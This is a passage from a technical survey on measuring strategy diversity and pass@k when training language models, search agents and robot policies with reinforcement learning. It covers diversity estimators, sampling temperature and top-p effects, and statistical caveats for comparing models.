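After removing the wrong outputs, the evaluator has to decide whether to count strategies per attempt or per correct output. For example, a base model might have two strategies that each succeed 5% of the time, and training might raise the first to 85% and leave the second at 5%.

| | Success rate | Strategies in 8 attempts | Strategies in 8 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.99 |
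| Trained model | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.37 |

The count per attempt doubles because the main strategy has become reliable. The count per correct output falls because the solutions have become more alike, even though the rarer strategy is as easy to sample as before. The count per attempt is the relevant one for predicting which strategies will be sampled in further training. Comparing variety between policies with different success rates requires the same number of correct outputs from each.

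*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with another training method, VEPO, using equal numbers of correct solutions. It keeps the 441 MATH-500 problems on which both models gave at least eight correct answers in 32 attempts, draws eight correct solutions per model for each problem, and averages over 10,000 random draws. (The estimator gives this average exactly if n is the number of correct outputs and k is 8.) This discards the 59 problems that at least one of the models solved least often, where rare strategies may matter most.

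An audit judged about 93% of each model's correct answers in this comparison to be logically sound. The remaining roughly 7% could add invalid strategies to the count.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, measure variety among all solutions and among only the correct ones. In their system, a planner writes four different outlines and a second model develops each into a solution. GPT-5-mini names the key concept in each solution and groups the concepts. "Overall diversity" is the number of groups among 64 solutions. "Useful diversity" is the number of groups among the correct solutions, divided by the number of correct solutions.

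On three years of AIME problems, an untrained planner produced the highest overall diversity, but a planner trained to maximize pass@4 produced the highest useful diversity (variety among successful approaches), at 15.9%.

Useful diversity divides the number of distinct strategies by the number of correct solutions, so it favors policies that rarely succeed. A policy with 40 correct solutions using four strategies scores 10%, while a policy with two correct solutions using a single strategy scores 50%. In this experiment, the trained planner had a slightly higher pass@1 than the other methods, so the bias worked against it and its lead is probably real.

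Wu, Bai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.32 between solution diversity and pass@4, calculated from 16 points. With so few points, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. The correlation between outline diversity and pass@4 was 0.59, which is better evidence that diversity helps.

Diversity measurements also need to control for length, because a long solution has more room for unusual words, and a long chain of thought may try several approaches before one works. *The Illusion of Diversity* pairs solutions of similar length within each problem. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* tells its summarizer to describe only the approach behind the final answer, so a response that tries several approaches counts only once. As a result, a policy that tries geometry, gives up and finishes with algebra gets no credit for the geometry.

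### Strategies that haven't appeared yet

The unbiased estimator only works up to k = n, but ecologists have long used the rarest species in a sample to estimate how many species it missed. If f₁ strategies appear exactly once among n correct outputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next correct output uses a new strategy is f₁/n. Chao's estimator gives an estimated lower bound of f₁²/(2f₂) on the number of unseen strategies, where f₂ is the number of strategies that appear exactly twice.

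Suppose 64 correct outputs use seven strategies, which appear 40, 15, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three strategies appear only once, so the chance that the next correct output uses a new strategy is about 3/64, or 5%. Chao's lower-bound estimate is 4.5 unseen strategies.

A related formula predicts how many new strategies will turn up in another tn outputs. If a strategy appears λ times on average in n outputs, the chance that it is absent from those and present in the next tn is approximately e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the second factor as a power series gives terms of the form e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!, which is the chance that the strategy appears exactly i times in the first n. Summing over strategies and replacing these chances with the observed counts fᵢ gives

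tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − …

From the 64 outputs above, the formula predicts one new strategy in the next 64 (t = 1). It breaks down for the next 128 (t = 2), because the strategy that appeared 15 times contributes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 to the estimate and the one that appeared 40 times contributes about minus a trillion.

*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version that drops the terms after i = 20, shrinks the later ones that remain and replaces negative totals with zero. The paper uses it to choose varied examples for a prompt, not to count strategies. Smoothing keeps the forecast stable, but it can't supply information that the sample lacks. For example, if a policy had a hundred strategies with a probability of one in a million each, 64 outputs would almost certainly include none of them.

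Grouping errors do even more damage, because these estimators depend heavily on strategies that appear once, and a mislabeled solution often ends up in a group by itself. If the three single solutions in the example were really unusual wordings of the most common strategy, f₁ and Chao's estimate should both be zero. Instead, three wrong labels out of 64 would have created three false strategies and a forecast of at least 4.5 more. Good–Turing applied to QUATRO's text clusters would predict that more than half of further correct outputs will fall in new clusters.

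### What counts as the same strategy?

All these counts depend on a rule for when two solutions use the same strategy, and reasonable rules differ. Yang and colleagues count the generating-function solution to the cube-tower problem as casework. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a judge instructed to distinguish solutions that use different mathematical tools, or different structures such as an explicit formula and a recurrence. Under that rule, the generating-function solution could count as a third strategy.

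The choice of rule can change which policy scores higher. Policy A finds 2.08 strategies in eight attempts and policy B finds 1.00. If a coarser rule treats A's three strategies as variants of one, both policies score 1.00. If a finer rule splits B's strategy into five variants with a probability of 0.1 each and leaves A's strategies unchanged, B scores 2.85 to A's 2.08. Pass@8 is the same under all three rules.

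One way to fix the rule in advance is to use a list of known methods. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) collects human solutions to each problem, typically three to five, and measures how many of the methods in them a model recovers in n attempts, a metric it calls cover@n. On 20 AIME problems, the model trained with the paper's training method tied with an instruction-tuned baseline on 16 and did better on the other four. If each of those four differences were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the trained model with probability 1/16.

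Counting against a fixed list misses methods that aren't on it. Yang and colleagues counted 184 strategies for Gemini, the most varied of their four models, and 34 of these were missing from the human solutions. Petrov and colleagues found that 24% of correct model solutions fell outside every human group, often because the models used coordinates or complex numbers in geometry. Their collection of human solutions wasn't exhaustive, so these methods aren't necessarily new to mathematics.

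The measured diversity also depends on how the evaluator obtains the solutions. When Petrov and colleagues asked for several methods in one reply, the average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39. But the resulting ranking of models by diversity had almost no correlation (0.07) with the ranking from separate samples. It correlated closely (0.90) with the ranking by how well the models could carry out a technique on request. A model's ability to list alternatives is therefore a poor guide to how often it will sample them, and GRPO learns only from what the policy samples.

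To compare a model before and after training, the evaluator should at least pool both sets of solutions, hide which model wrote each one, and group them all by the same rule. Repeating the count with a coarser and a finer rule would then show whether the difference between the models depends on how fine the rule is. Some tasks allow a mechanical rule, like the program that Moussa and colleagues used to sort database queries by structure. Such a rule gives the same count every time, but it can still separate a join from a subquery when the database would execute them identically.

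## What changes when the policy acts over many steps?

A policy that acts over many steps, such as one that searches documents or moves a robot arm, gets new information after each action and can use it to choose the next one, so what it can solve depends on more than the number of attempts. Pass@k treats each attempt as a single unit, however many steps it contains. Actions are also often easier to sort into strategies than written solutions, because a program can record which documents an agent opened or which side of an obstacle a robot passed on.

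### Why more attempts can't always replace more steps

If an agent is asked for the nationality of a film's director and doesn't know the film, it must search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. It can't write the second search until it has seen the result of the first.

Extra attempts can make up for a missing search only when the missing information is easy to guess. Suppose the agent may search only once per attempt. It can find the director's name and guess the nationality, and 64 attempts would probably include the right guess. If the question is about the director's date of birth instead, and the date could be any day in a span of 60 years, 64 random guesses have about a 0.3% chance of including it. A single attempt with two searches could look it up.

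*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that, without the tool, a model can produce the text a search would have returned only by guessing it token by token. The chance of success falls exponentially with the model's uncertainty about that text, so each extra ten bits of uncertainty multiplies the number of attempts it needs by about a thousand.

### Limiting attempts and rounds separately

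In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) vary both the number of attempts, k, and the maximum number of rounds of interaction with the environment per attempt, T. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds within T rounds. They estimate it by applying the usual pass@k estimator to a separate batch of attempts for each T. At T = 0, the agent must answer without tools, and the metric is ordinary pass@k.

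The paper includes a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as k or T grows. For T, the proof assumes that an attempt that succeeds under a short limit would proceed the same way under a longer one, but the measurements contradict this assumption. On one type of question, the base model's success rate was 0.316 with up to two searches and 0.186 with up to five, based on 6,400 attempts at each limit. A likely reason is that a short limit makes the agent answer early, when its answer is right, while a longer one lets it keep searching and end up with a wrong answer. A comparison of two policies at a single T can therefore depend on how well that limit suits each policy.

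### A search agent before and after training

Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Half were comparison questions, whose two searches don't depend on each other. The other half were sequential questions, like the one about the director. For each question, the search tool returned the best match from a collection of ten paragraphs, only two of which were relevant.

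The researchers trained one copy with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per question, built from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. They tested all three models on 100 new questions of each type and on 100 MATH-500 problems without tools. The table gives the number of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotPotQA questions.

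| | Base model | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Sequential questions | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The comparison questions are weak evidence about searching, because many of them have only two possible answers. With no searches allowed, the supervised model still got 67 of the 100 right at least once.

On the sequential questions, the base model and the GRPO model swap places as k grows.

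| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.363 | 0.535 | 0.675 | 0.770 |
| GRPO | 0.335 | 0.541 | 0.690 | 0.810 |
| Supervised | 0.274 | 0.489 | 0.641 | 0.730 |

Yue and colleagues found the opposite crossover in mathematics, where the trained models led at k = 1 and the base models led at large k. Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO made the model slightly less reliable but able to solve problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts.

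The results at smaller T show how much the second search contributed. In 64 attempts, the base model solved 3 of the sequential questions with no searches, 67 with one, 76 with two and 77 with five. So for most of these questions, repeated attempts made up for the missing second search, presumably because the model could guess or remember the rest. The GRPO model also levelled off at two searches, so it had not learned to chain more than two.

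### Did GRPO make new questions solvable?

The GRPO model solved five sequential questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time (exact sign test), so the four-question lead could easily be due to chance.

The comparison questions split the same way, five to one, so these counts don't support the paper's claim that the expansion is specific to questions with dependent searches. Pooling the two types gives ten to two, with a p-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence that GRPO helped with search questions in general. But these results come from one training run, and the GRPO model's score on sequential questions rose from 78 to 81 in the last 150 of its 1,000 steps, so its lead of four on those questions is hardly larger than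 the change between two checkpoints.

The difference between the two training methods is better supported. The GRPO model solved nine sequential questions that the supervised model missed, while the supervised model solved only one that the GRPO model missed (p ≈ 0.02). Zhai and colleagues attribute this difference to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same questions. But the supervised model also depended on demonstrations built from a fixed template, and better demonstrations might have closed the gap.

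Even a statistically significant gain wouldn't show that the base model could never solve the new questions. With a success rate of 1%, it would fail all 64 attempts at a question 53% of the time. When Zhai and colleagues simulated new batches of 64 attempts from the observed success rates, the GRPO model solved 77.2 sequential questions on average instead of 81, so it must have solved several of them only once or twice. The simulation's 95% intervals were 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost. The simulation assumes that a model would never solve a question it failed 64 times, so it can't account for rare successes that the first batch missed.

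On all five gained questions, the base model found the paragraph with the linking name but failed at the next step. It repeated the first search in different words, made the second one too specific, or picked the wrong name. This looks more like a low success rate than an inability. Zhai and colleagues explain GRPO's gain as a shift of probability among strategies the base model already had. If so, the base model should also solve these questions given enough samples, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about "any sampling budget".

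They also argue that GRPO changed how the model reasons about search results more than what it searches for. In the GRPO model's successful attempts, the search text had a perplexity of 2.07 under the base model, and the reasoning had 3.08. But reasoning may be less predictable than search terms in any model's output, and they give no matching figures for the base model's own attempts. In another test, they gave both models the search results that one of them had collected and asked only for the answer. With the base model's results, the base model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the GRPO model 11. With the GRPO model's results, both answered 12 of 81. These differences are too small to show whether the improvement came from the searches or from the reasoning about their results.

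Other studies of tool use disagree about whether training expands what a model can do. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent stayed ahead of its base model as k grew, and takes this as a sign that training over many turns can do so. However, a trained agent that had only become more reliable could also lead at every k tested. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gave models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a tool for running code and tested them on four sets of competition problems. At large k, the base model with a suitable prompt had the highest pass@k, ahead of the model trained by reinforcement learning, so access to a tool is not enough to prevent a crossover.

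### A threefold loss of variety and four lost questions

Zhai and colleagues also counted how many different search sequences each model produced in 64 attempts at each sequential question, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and surrounding punctuation. On average, the base model produced 40.1 different sequences per question, the GRPO model 45.5 and the supervised model 14.7.

Supervised training thus removed almost two thirds of the variety, but pass@64 fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The supervised model lost seven questions and gained three, a split that chance would produce about a third of the time. The pass@64 scores alone wouldn't have revealed any change, and the full curve wouldn't have helped. A policy that has narrowed to one good strategy should do well at k = 1 and fall behind at larger k, but the supervised model trailed the base model by 9 points at k = 1 and 4 points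 at k = 64, which looks like a less reliable model catching up as k grows.

However, pass@k may have barely changed because the lost variety was mostly in wording. Searches for "director of" a film and "who directed" it count as different, but in a collection of ten paragraphs they will often return the same one. The demonstrations used exact paragraph titles as search terms. A model that learned to do this would write far fewer distinct searches while still looking up the film and then its director. The count of distinct searches also includes failed attempts. Counting the distinct sequences of paragraphs retrieved in successful attempts would have been a better test of whether any strategies disappeared.

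The base model did not produce 83.9% of the GRPO model's sequences in its 64 attempts at the same question, but a second batch from the base model would also contain many new sequences.

Search agents can also vary within an attempt. *KARL* counts how many different documents an agent retrieves over successive searches, and this number rose after reinforcement learning even though it wasn't part of the reward. An agent could still retrieve the same fifty documents in every attempt, in which case repeated attempts would add little.

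*Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B four times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. When all four attempts failed, their first searches tended to be more alike, and the documents they retrieved overlapped more. Each search depends on what the agent has already read, so attempts that begin alike tend to stay alike. The attempts are still independent draws from the policy, so the pass@k formula still applies, but the policy puts most of its probability on one opening. The correlation doesn't prove that more varied openings would have helped, because a hard question may have only one obvious first search, and that search may find nothing useful.

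### Labelling what a robot does

In many robot tasks, researchers can list the possible behaviors in advance and write a program that recognizes them. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) does this for D3IL, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a policy learns by imitating human demonstrations. In one task, a robot arm has to get past six obstacles, which it can do in 24 ways. The researchers recorded four demonstrations of each way, so a policy that imitated the data perfectly would use all 24 equally often.

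If π(β) is the share of a policy's attempts that show behavior β, and there are B possible behaviors, the behavior entropy is

−Σ π(β) log_B π(β).

When the base of the logarithm is B, the number of possible behaviors, the entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always does the same thing, to 1, when it uses every behavior equally. Raising B to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of behaviors. In a task with four ways of pushing two blocks to two targets, one policy had a success rate of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.07, while another had a success rate of 0.92 and an entropy of 0.86. Their success rates were similar, but the first policy effectively used 1.1 behaviors and the second 3.3.

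Behavior entropy can be high even if a policy always acts the same way from a given starting state. Suppose a policy always pushes the red block first when it starts on the left and the blue block first when it starts on the right. Its entropy over both starting positions is as high as that of a policy that chooses at random each time, but repeated attempts from the same position are identical. Jia and colleagues therefore also define a conditional entropy, which they compute for each starting state and then average, and which is zero for the policy that never varies.

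Pass@k is also useless when every attempt is identical. The arm in the obstacle task always starts from the same position, so a deterministic policy either always succeeds or always fails, and its pass@k is the same for every k. The pass@k of one such policy averaged 0.833 over six training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.408, which is what five runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would give.

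Entropy should also be reported with a success rate. On D3IL's block-stacking task, *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) suggests that one policy's competitive entropy on the third block came from random actions, since the policy seldom placed the first two.

Quality-diversity search is an older approach that aims to collect many different good behaviors. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features, such as how high a walking robot lifts each foot, and divides the space of possible values into cells. According to *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm starts with random solutions, then repeatedly picks some from the collection, alters or combines them, and measures the features and quality of the results.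 A new solution enters its cell only if the cell is empty or holds a worse one. Mouret and Clune point out that such a collection gives a robot other behaviors to try when its usual one stops working.

Coverage is the fraction of cells that are occupied. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports it alongside the QD-score, which adds up the quality of the solutions in all the cells. Twelve cells with a quality of 0.5 and six with a quality of 1 both score 6, so you can't tell from the QD-score alone how varied a collection is.

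Coverage in MAP-Elites describes a collection of policies, since each cell can hold a different one. To measure a single policy, an evaluator can run it k times and count the distinct cells that its successful attempts reach. The distinct-strategy formula gives the expected count, with cells in place of strategies. The result again depends on the size of the cells.

### Robot policies before and after reinforcement learning

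In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) measured success and variety on the same robot policies before and after reinforcement learning. They first trained diffusion policies by imitation. These policies produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. A program assigned each attempt to a mode, one of the recognized ways of doing the task. They call a mode solved if its success rate is at least 80%. The table shows results averaged over three training runs for DPPO, which updates the diffusion policy directly. The entropy is over modes and runs from 0 to 1.

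| Task | Success: before | after | Modes solved: before | after | Entropy: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Lift | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Avoid | 0.94 | 1.00 | 20 of 24 | 6.3 of 24 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

On Avoid, an obstacle task with 24 routes, the policy lost about two thirds of the routes it had solved before training. Three other training methods left only one or two routes. Pass@k could hardly reflect this loss because it was near its maximum both before and after training. If the initial success rate of 0.94 applies to every attempt, pass@2 was already 99.6% before training, and the trained policy always succeeds.

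Longhini and colleagues suggest that the routes disappeared because some are shorter than others. In standard reinforcement learning, rewards count for more when they arrive sooner, so a policy gets more reward by always taking a short route, even though every route reaches the goal. If so, the training objective itself favors this narrowing, and more samples per update wouldn't prevent it. On Reach, the other three methods used both modes nearly equally, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

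The Lift results show why the number of modes solved is not enough by itself. That number rose from zero to one, but the entropy fell almost to zero. Before training, the robot tried both ways of lifting and was bad at both. Afterwards, it was good at one and almost never tried the other.

Longhini and colleagues reduced the losses by adding an extra reward. They gave the policy a code at the start of each attempt and rewarded it when a second network could work out the code from the robot's movements, so different codes had to lead to visibly different behavior. With this reward, three of the training methods solved 7 to 10 of the 24 routes on Avoid, and success stayed at 0.94 or higher.

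Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, report what looks like the opposite result. They studied π₀, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Starting from a version that had already learned by imitation, they trained it on a simulated pick-and-place task, and its success rate rose from 41% to 75%. During training, its attempts became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied.

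Both changes can happen together because the total includes the variety among failures, which shrinks as failures become rarer. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with GRPO and found that its attempts grew steadily more alike while its success rate levelled off early. They measured all attempts together, so we can't tell from their result whether the successful attempts became less varied.

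Li and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions, so differences in starting conditions between the compared attempts can't explain their finding. But as a policy improves, it begins to succeed from harder starts, where successful attempts may naturally be more varied. The comparison uses the model's internal features and aligns the attempts in time, so that a slow and a fast version of the same movement count as similar. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, these features may not separate real differences in strategy from incidental motion.

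They also drew up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting conditions and computed pass@k and Coverage@K, their measure of how much of a reference set of successful behaviors K attempts recover. The policy trained with reinforcement learning scored much higher on both at small k, but the pass@k gap closed as k grew. Part of its Coverage@K lead comes from succeeding more often, since eight attempts contain about six successes at a rate of 75% and about three at 41%. The reference set consists of the imitation-trained policy's own successes, so a behavior that only the reinforcement learning policy uses earns no credit.

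A policy may also have narrowed before reinforcement learning begins. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained standard diffusion policies on balanced demonstrations and found that a single mode accounted for more than 95% of attempts in three two-mode tasks: pushing a block, stacking blocks and placing bread. The favored mode could differ between training runs, so pooling the runs could have made each policy seem more varied than it was. Reinforcement learning that starts from a policy like this has little variety left to remove.

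Keeping several behaviors might help a robot when conditions change. Li and colleagues tested this with DRIVE, a training method that gives a successful attempt a bonus for differing from the other attempts in its group. In simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, DRIVE raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 53.4% for the π₀ model and from 71.1% to 73.1% for the newer π₀.₅. On a real two-armed robot facing new objects, backgrounds and lighting, successes rose from 77 to 88 out of 120 trials, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

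## How much do sampling settings and the test set decide the result?

Sampling settings and test problems often decide which of two policies leads at large k, because the gap there is usually only a few points. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a model they trained from it by GRPO, using 120 AIME problems. At temperature 0.6, the base model's pass@256 was 61.6% and the trained model's was 61.4%. The trained model scored 58.3% at temperature 0.4 and 59.1% at 0.8. If they had tested it only at 0.4, they would have reported that training lowered pass@256 by about 3 points. They didn't vary the base model's temperature, so its best score might also be higher than 61.6%.

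### Temperature

A temperature below 1 suppresses unlikely tokens more in a peaked distribution than in a flat one. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 turns token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.66 and 0.34, so the less likely token loses about a sixth of its probability. The same change turns 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.993 and 0.007, so the less likely token loses 85%. If training has made a model more peaked, a shared temperature of 0.6 suppresses its rare continuations more than the base model's. Yue and colleagues allowed for this by raising the trained model's temperature until the two models' entropies matched, but that tests only one alternative setting.

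Higher temperatures don't help every peaked model. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studied models trained to be more confident in their own outputs, without checking whether those outputs were right. Their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the temperature rose, while the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning often improved. Comparing the two kinds of model at any single temperature would therefore favor one of them.

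The best temperature for a benchmark can also depend on k, because its problems can have different best temperatures. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) explains that on a single problem, the temperature with the highest success rate p is best for every k, since 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises with p. In one of Jeong's benchmark examples, half the problems have a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and the other half 0.25 + 0.15t. The best temperature is 0 for k = 1, 0.32 for k = 3 and 0.67 for k = 10, because extra attempts help most on the harder half. Codex showed the same pattern, with a best temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The best temperature doesn't always rise with k, and in another of Jeong's examples it falls from 1 towards 0.42 as k grows.

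Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how success rates vary with temperature for four models on coding, mathematics and social-reasoning questions. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak, but the temperature at which it peaked varied between questions. Questions with success rates near 1/k affect pass@k most. For pass@128, the range that matters is about 0.1% to 2.4% by their formula.

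Pooling samples from several temperatures avoids having to choose one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested this with four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. Pooling temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points over temperature 0.6 alone, but the pool contained about 12 times as many samples. For a fairer comparison, Wu et al. drew 13,312 samples per AIME 2025 problem at one temperature. These solved no more problems than 1,024 samples had, once a judge discarded lucky guesses, while the pool solved two more of the 30.

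Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of k. Much of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each k. Splitting the attempts evenly between two temperatures gives each question only half as many attempts at its better temperature. If two hard questions have the same peak success rate but at different temperatures, splitting helps only when the success rate at a compromise temperature is less than half that peak.

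Pooling samples across temperatures can also make a comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues report that pooling let Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length, match a version that had further reinforcement learning, with each solving 27 of 30 problems. But the first model's samples came from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, while the second model's all came from 1.4.

A fair comparison tests both models over the same range of temperatures, or uses each model's best temperature for each k. The evaluator should choose that temperature on separate problems, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. The two sets of problems needn't match closely in difficulty. When Orly and colleagues heavily distorted the mix of difficulties used to choose the temperature, about 90% of the distortions lowered the score by less than a tenth.

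### Top-p truncation

Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.95, and discards the rest. If it discards the first token of a strategy, the policy will never sample that strategy, however large k is. Samplers usually apply the temperature first, so truncation discards more tokens at low temperatures.

Suppose a problem has only a geometric solution. Responses that begin with "Draw" always succeed and those that begin with "Expand" always fail. The base model begins with "Draw" 20% of the time and the trained model 10%.

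| Settings | Base: chance of "Draw" | Base: pass@32 | Trained: chance of "Draw" | Trained: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 20% | 99.9% | 10% | 96.6% |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 9.0% | 95.2% | 2.5% | 55.6% |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 9.0% | 95.2% | 0 | 0 |

Training only halved the chance of the geometric opening, but in the last row the trained model can never solve the problem. At temperature 0.6, its probability of "Expand" rises to 97.5%, which alone exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the sampler drops "Draw". With two possible openings, these settings remove any opening whose probability before temperature is applied is below about 15%. Zhang and colleagues, Le and colleagues and Deng and colleagues all used these settings.

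The same threshold also leaves some models with more tokens to choose from than others. Deng and colleagues counted the tokens in the top 95% of probability. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions had more of these tokens than the base model, but a model with further reinforcement learning did not.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more extreme restriction by always taking the base model's most likely token for the first 100 tokens, so all 16 attempts at a problem began identically. Pass@1 stayed close to its usual level, but pass@16 fell, as we would expect if some problems need a less common opening. Studies of rare strategies should therefore report at least one run without truncation, even though its outputs will contain more nonsense.

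### Prompt format and token limits

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's most likely first token was often the label that introduces the assistant's turn in a chat, so the model was continuing the chat format instead of starting a solution. The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2% and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%, which closed half the gap to the trained model's pass@16 of 40% without any training. However, the gain at k = 16 is only six problems, and the word came from the trained model, so it isn't a neutral choice of prompt. More generally, measured coverage is a lower bound on what a model can do, because an unsuitable prompt or the model's own underperformance can hide behavior.

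If the same share of responses fails on form on every problem, the model mainly needs more attempts to reach the same pass rate. The base model in Yang's example, which failed to end 78% of its responses, would need about 4.5 times as many attempts on hard problems as it would if it always finished. This shifts its pass@k curve to the right and can move or hide a crossover.

A token limit can distort the result more. If every correct solution a model writes to a problem is longer than the limit, the model's pass@k on that problem is zero for every k. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and the trained model's responses averaged 6,504, about twice the base model's 3,248. A lower limit would probably have hurt the trained model more. Wu and colleagues allowed 96,000 tokens of context when they compared models that reason at length. Reporting how many of each model's responses reached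 the limit or contained no answer would help readers distinguish these failures from mistakes in reasoning.

### Which k?

Le and colleagues stop at k = 32. They argue that a much larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer, adds noise and makes models harder to tell apart. The guessing baselines from earlier support the claim about flawed reasoning. Whether models become harder to tell apart depends on the test set, and in their own results their training method's lead widened as k grew to 32. A limit of 32 can also be too low. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a pass@32 of 0.83% on AIME 2025, which is less than one problem in 30, so the score gives almost no information about which problems it could solve with more attempts.

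Pass@32 mainly reflects problems with success rates of a few percent or more. It can support a claim about what a user will get from a few dozen samples, or what training with groups of that size is likely to find, but it is weak evidence that a rare solution has disappeared. If training lowers a problem's success rate from 1% to zero, pass@32 on that problem falls from 27% to zero, while pass@512 falls from 99% to zero.

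Claims about rare solutions therefore need hundreds or thousands of attempts and a check for lucky guesses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* reports results at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so readers can see both the gain in reliability and any loss of coverage.

### What an unsolved problem proves

If a policy fails a problem in all n attempts, its success rate p could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of n failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, stays above 5% until p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *REIN* (2026) gives the exact 95% upper limits as 31.2% after 8 failures, 17.1% after 16, 8.9% after 32 and 4.6% after 64. At a success rate of 4.6%, pass@1,024 is practically 1, so 64 failures are no evidence that the policy can't solve a problem in 1,024 attempts.

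Showing that a policy is unlikely to solve a problem even in many attempts takes far more samples than people usually draw. To be 95% confident that pass@1,024 is below 5% on a problem, an evaluator would need about 60,000 failures in a row. The usual error estimates don't reflect this uncertainty because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, the estimated standard error is zero when there are no successes.

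Deng and colleagues call a problem unsolvable for a model if it fails all k attempts. They used k = 640 on 60 AIME problems to compare a base model, a fine-tuned version and a version with further reinforcement learning. Each model solved some problems that another did not, and they conclude that training shifts the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems in both directions. But a model that fails 640 times could still have a success rate of 0.47%, which would give it a 99% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If two models both had a success rate of 1 in 640 on a problem, there would be a 46% chance that exactly one of them solved it in 640 attempts. Some of the apparent shift could therefore be noise.

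The same caution applies to comparisons between temperatures. Qwen3-4B solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9, and Wu and colleagues take this as an example of a problem that needs a particular temperature. If the success rates at the two temperatures were equal, both successes would still fall at the same temperature half the time.

### Test problems

Comparing coverage at a given k requires a test set with enough problems of the right difficulty. On MATH-500, Wu and colleagues' pooled sampling raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 97.0% to 97.8%. That is a gain of four problems, and the largest possible gain was 15. On AIME 2025, it raised the smallest model's coverage from 20.0% to 36.7%, but that was only five problems.

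Contamination, the leaking of test problems into the training data, can bias a comparison either way. If the base model memorized the answers during pretraining, it will succeed without exploring, and further training can add little. If the problems appear only in the reinforcement learning data, the trained model gets an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed problems that matched AIME 2022 or 2023 from their reinforcement learning data.

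Comparing two models problem by problem reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Suppose each model solves about 60% of 120 problems, but they disagree on only ten, seven of which favor the first model. The first model leads by 3.3 points, and the 110 problems on which they agree don't affect that lead. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets gives a standard error of 6.3 points for the difference, while comparing the models problem by problem gives 2.6.

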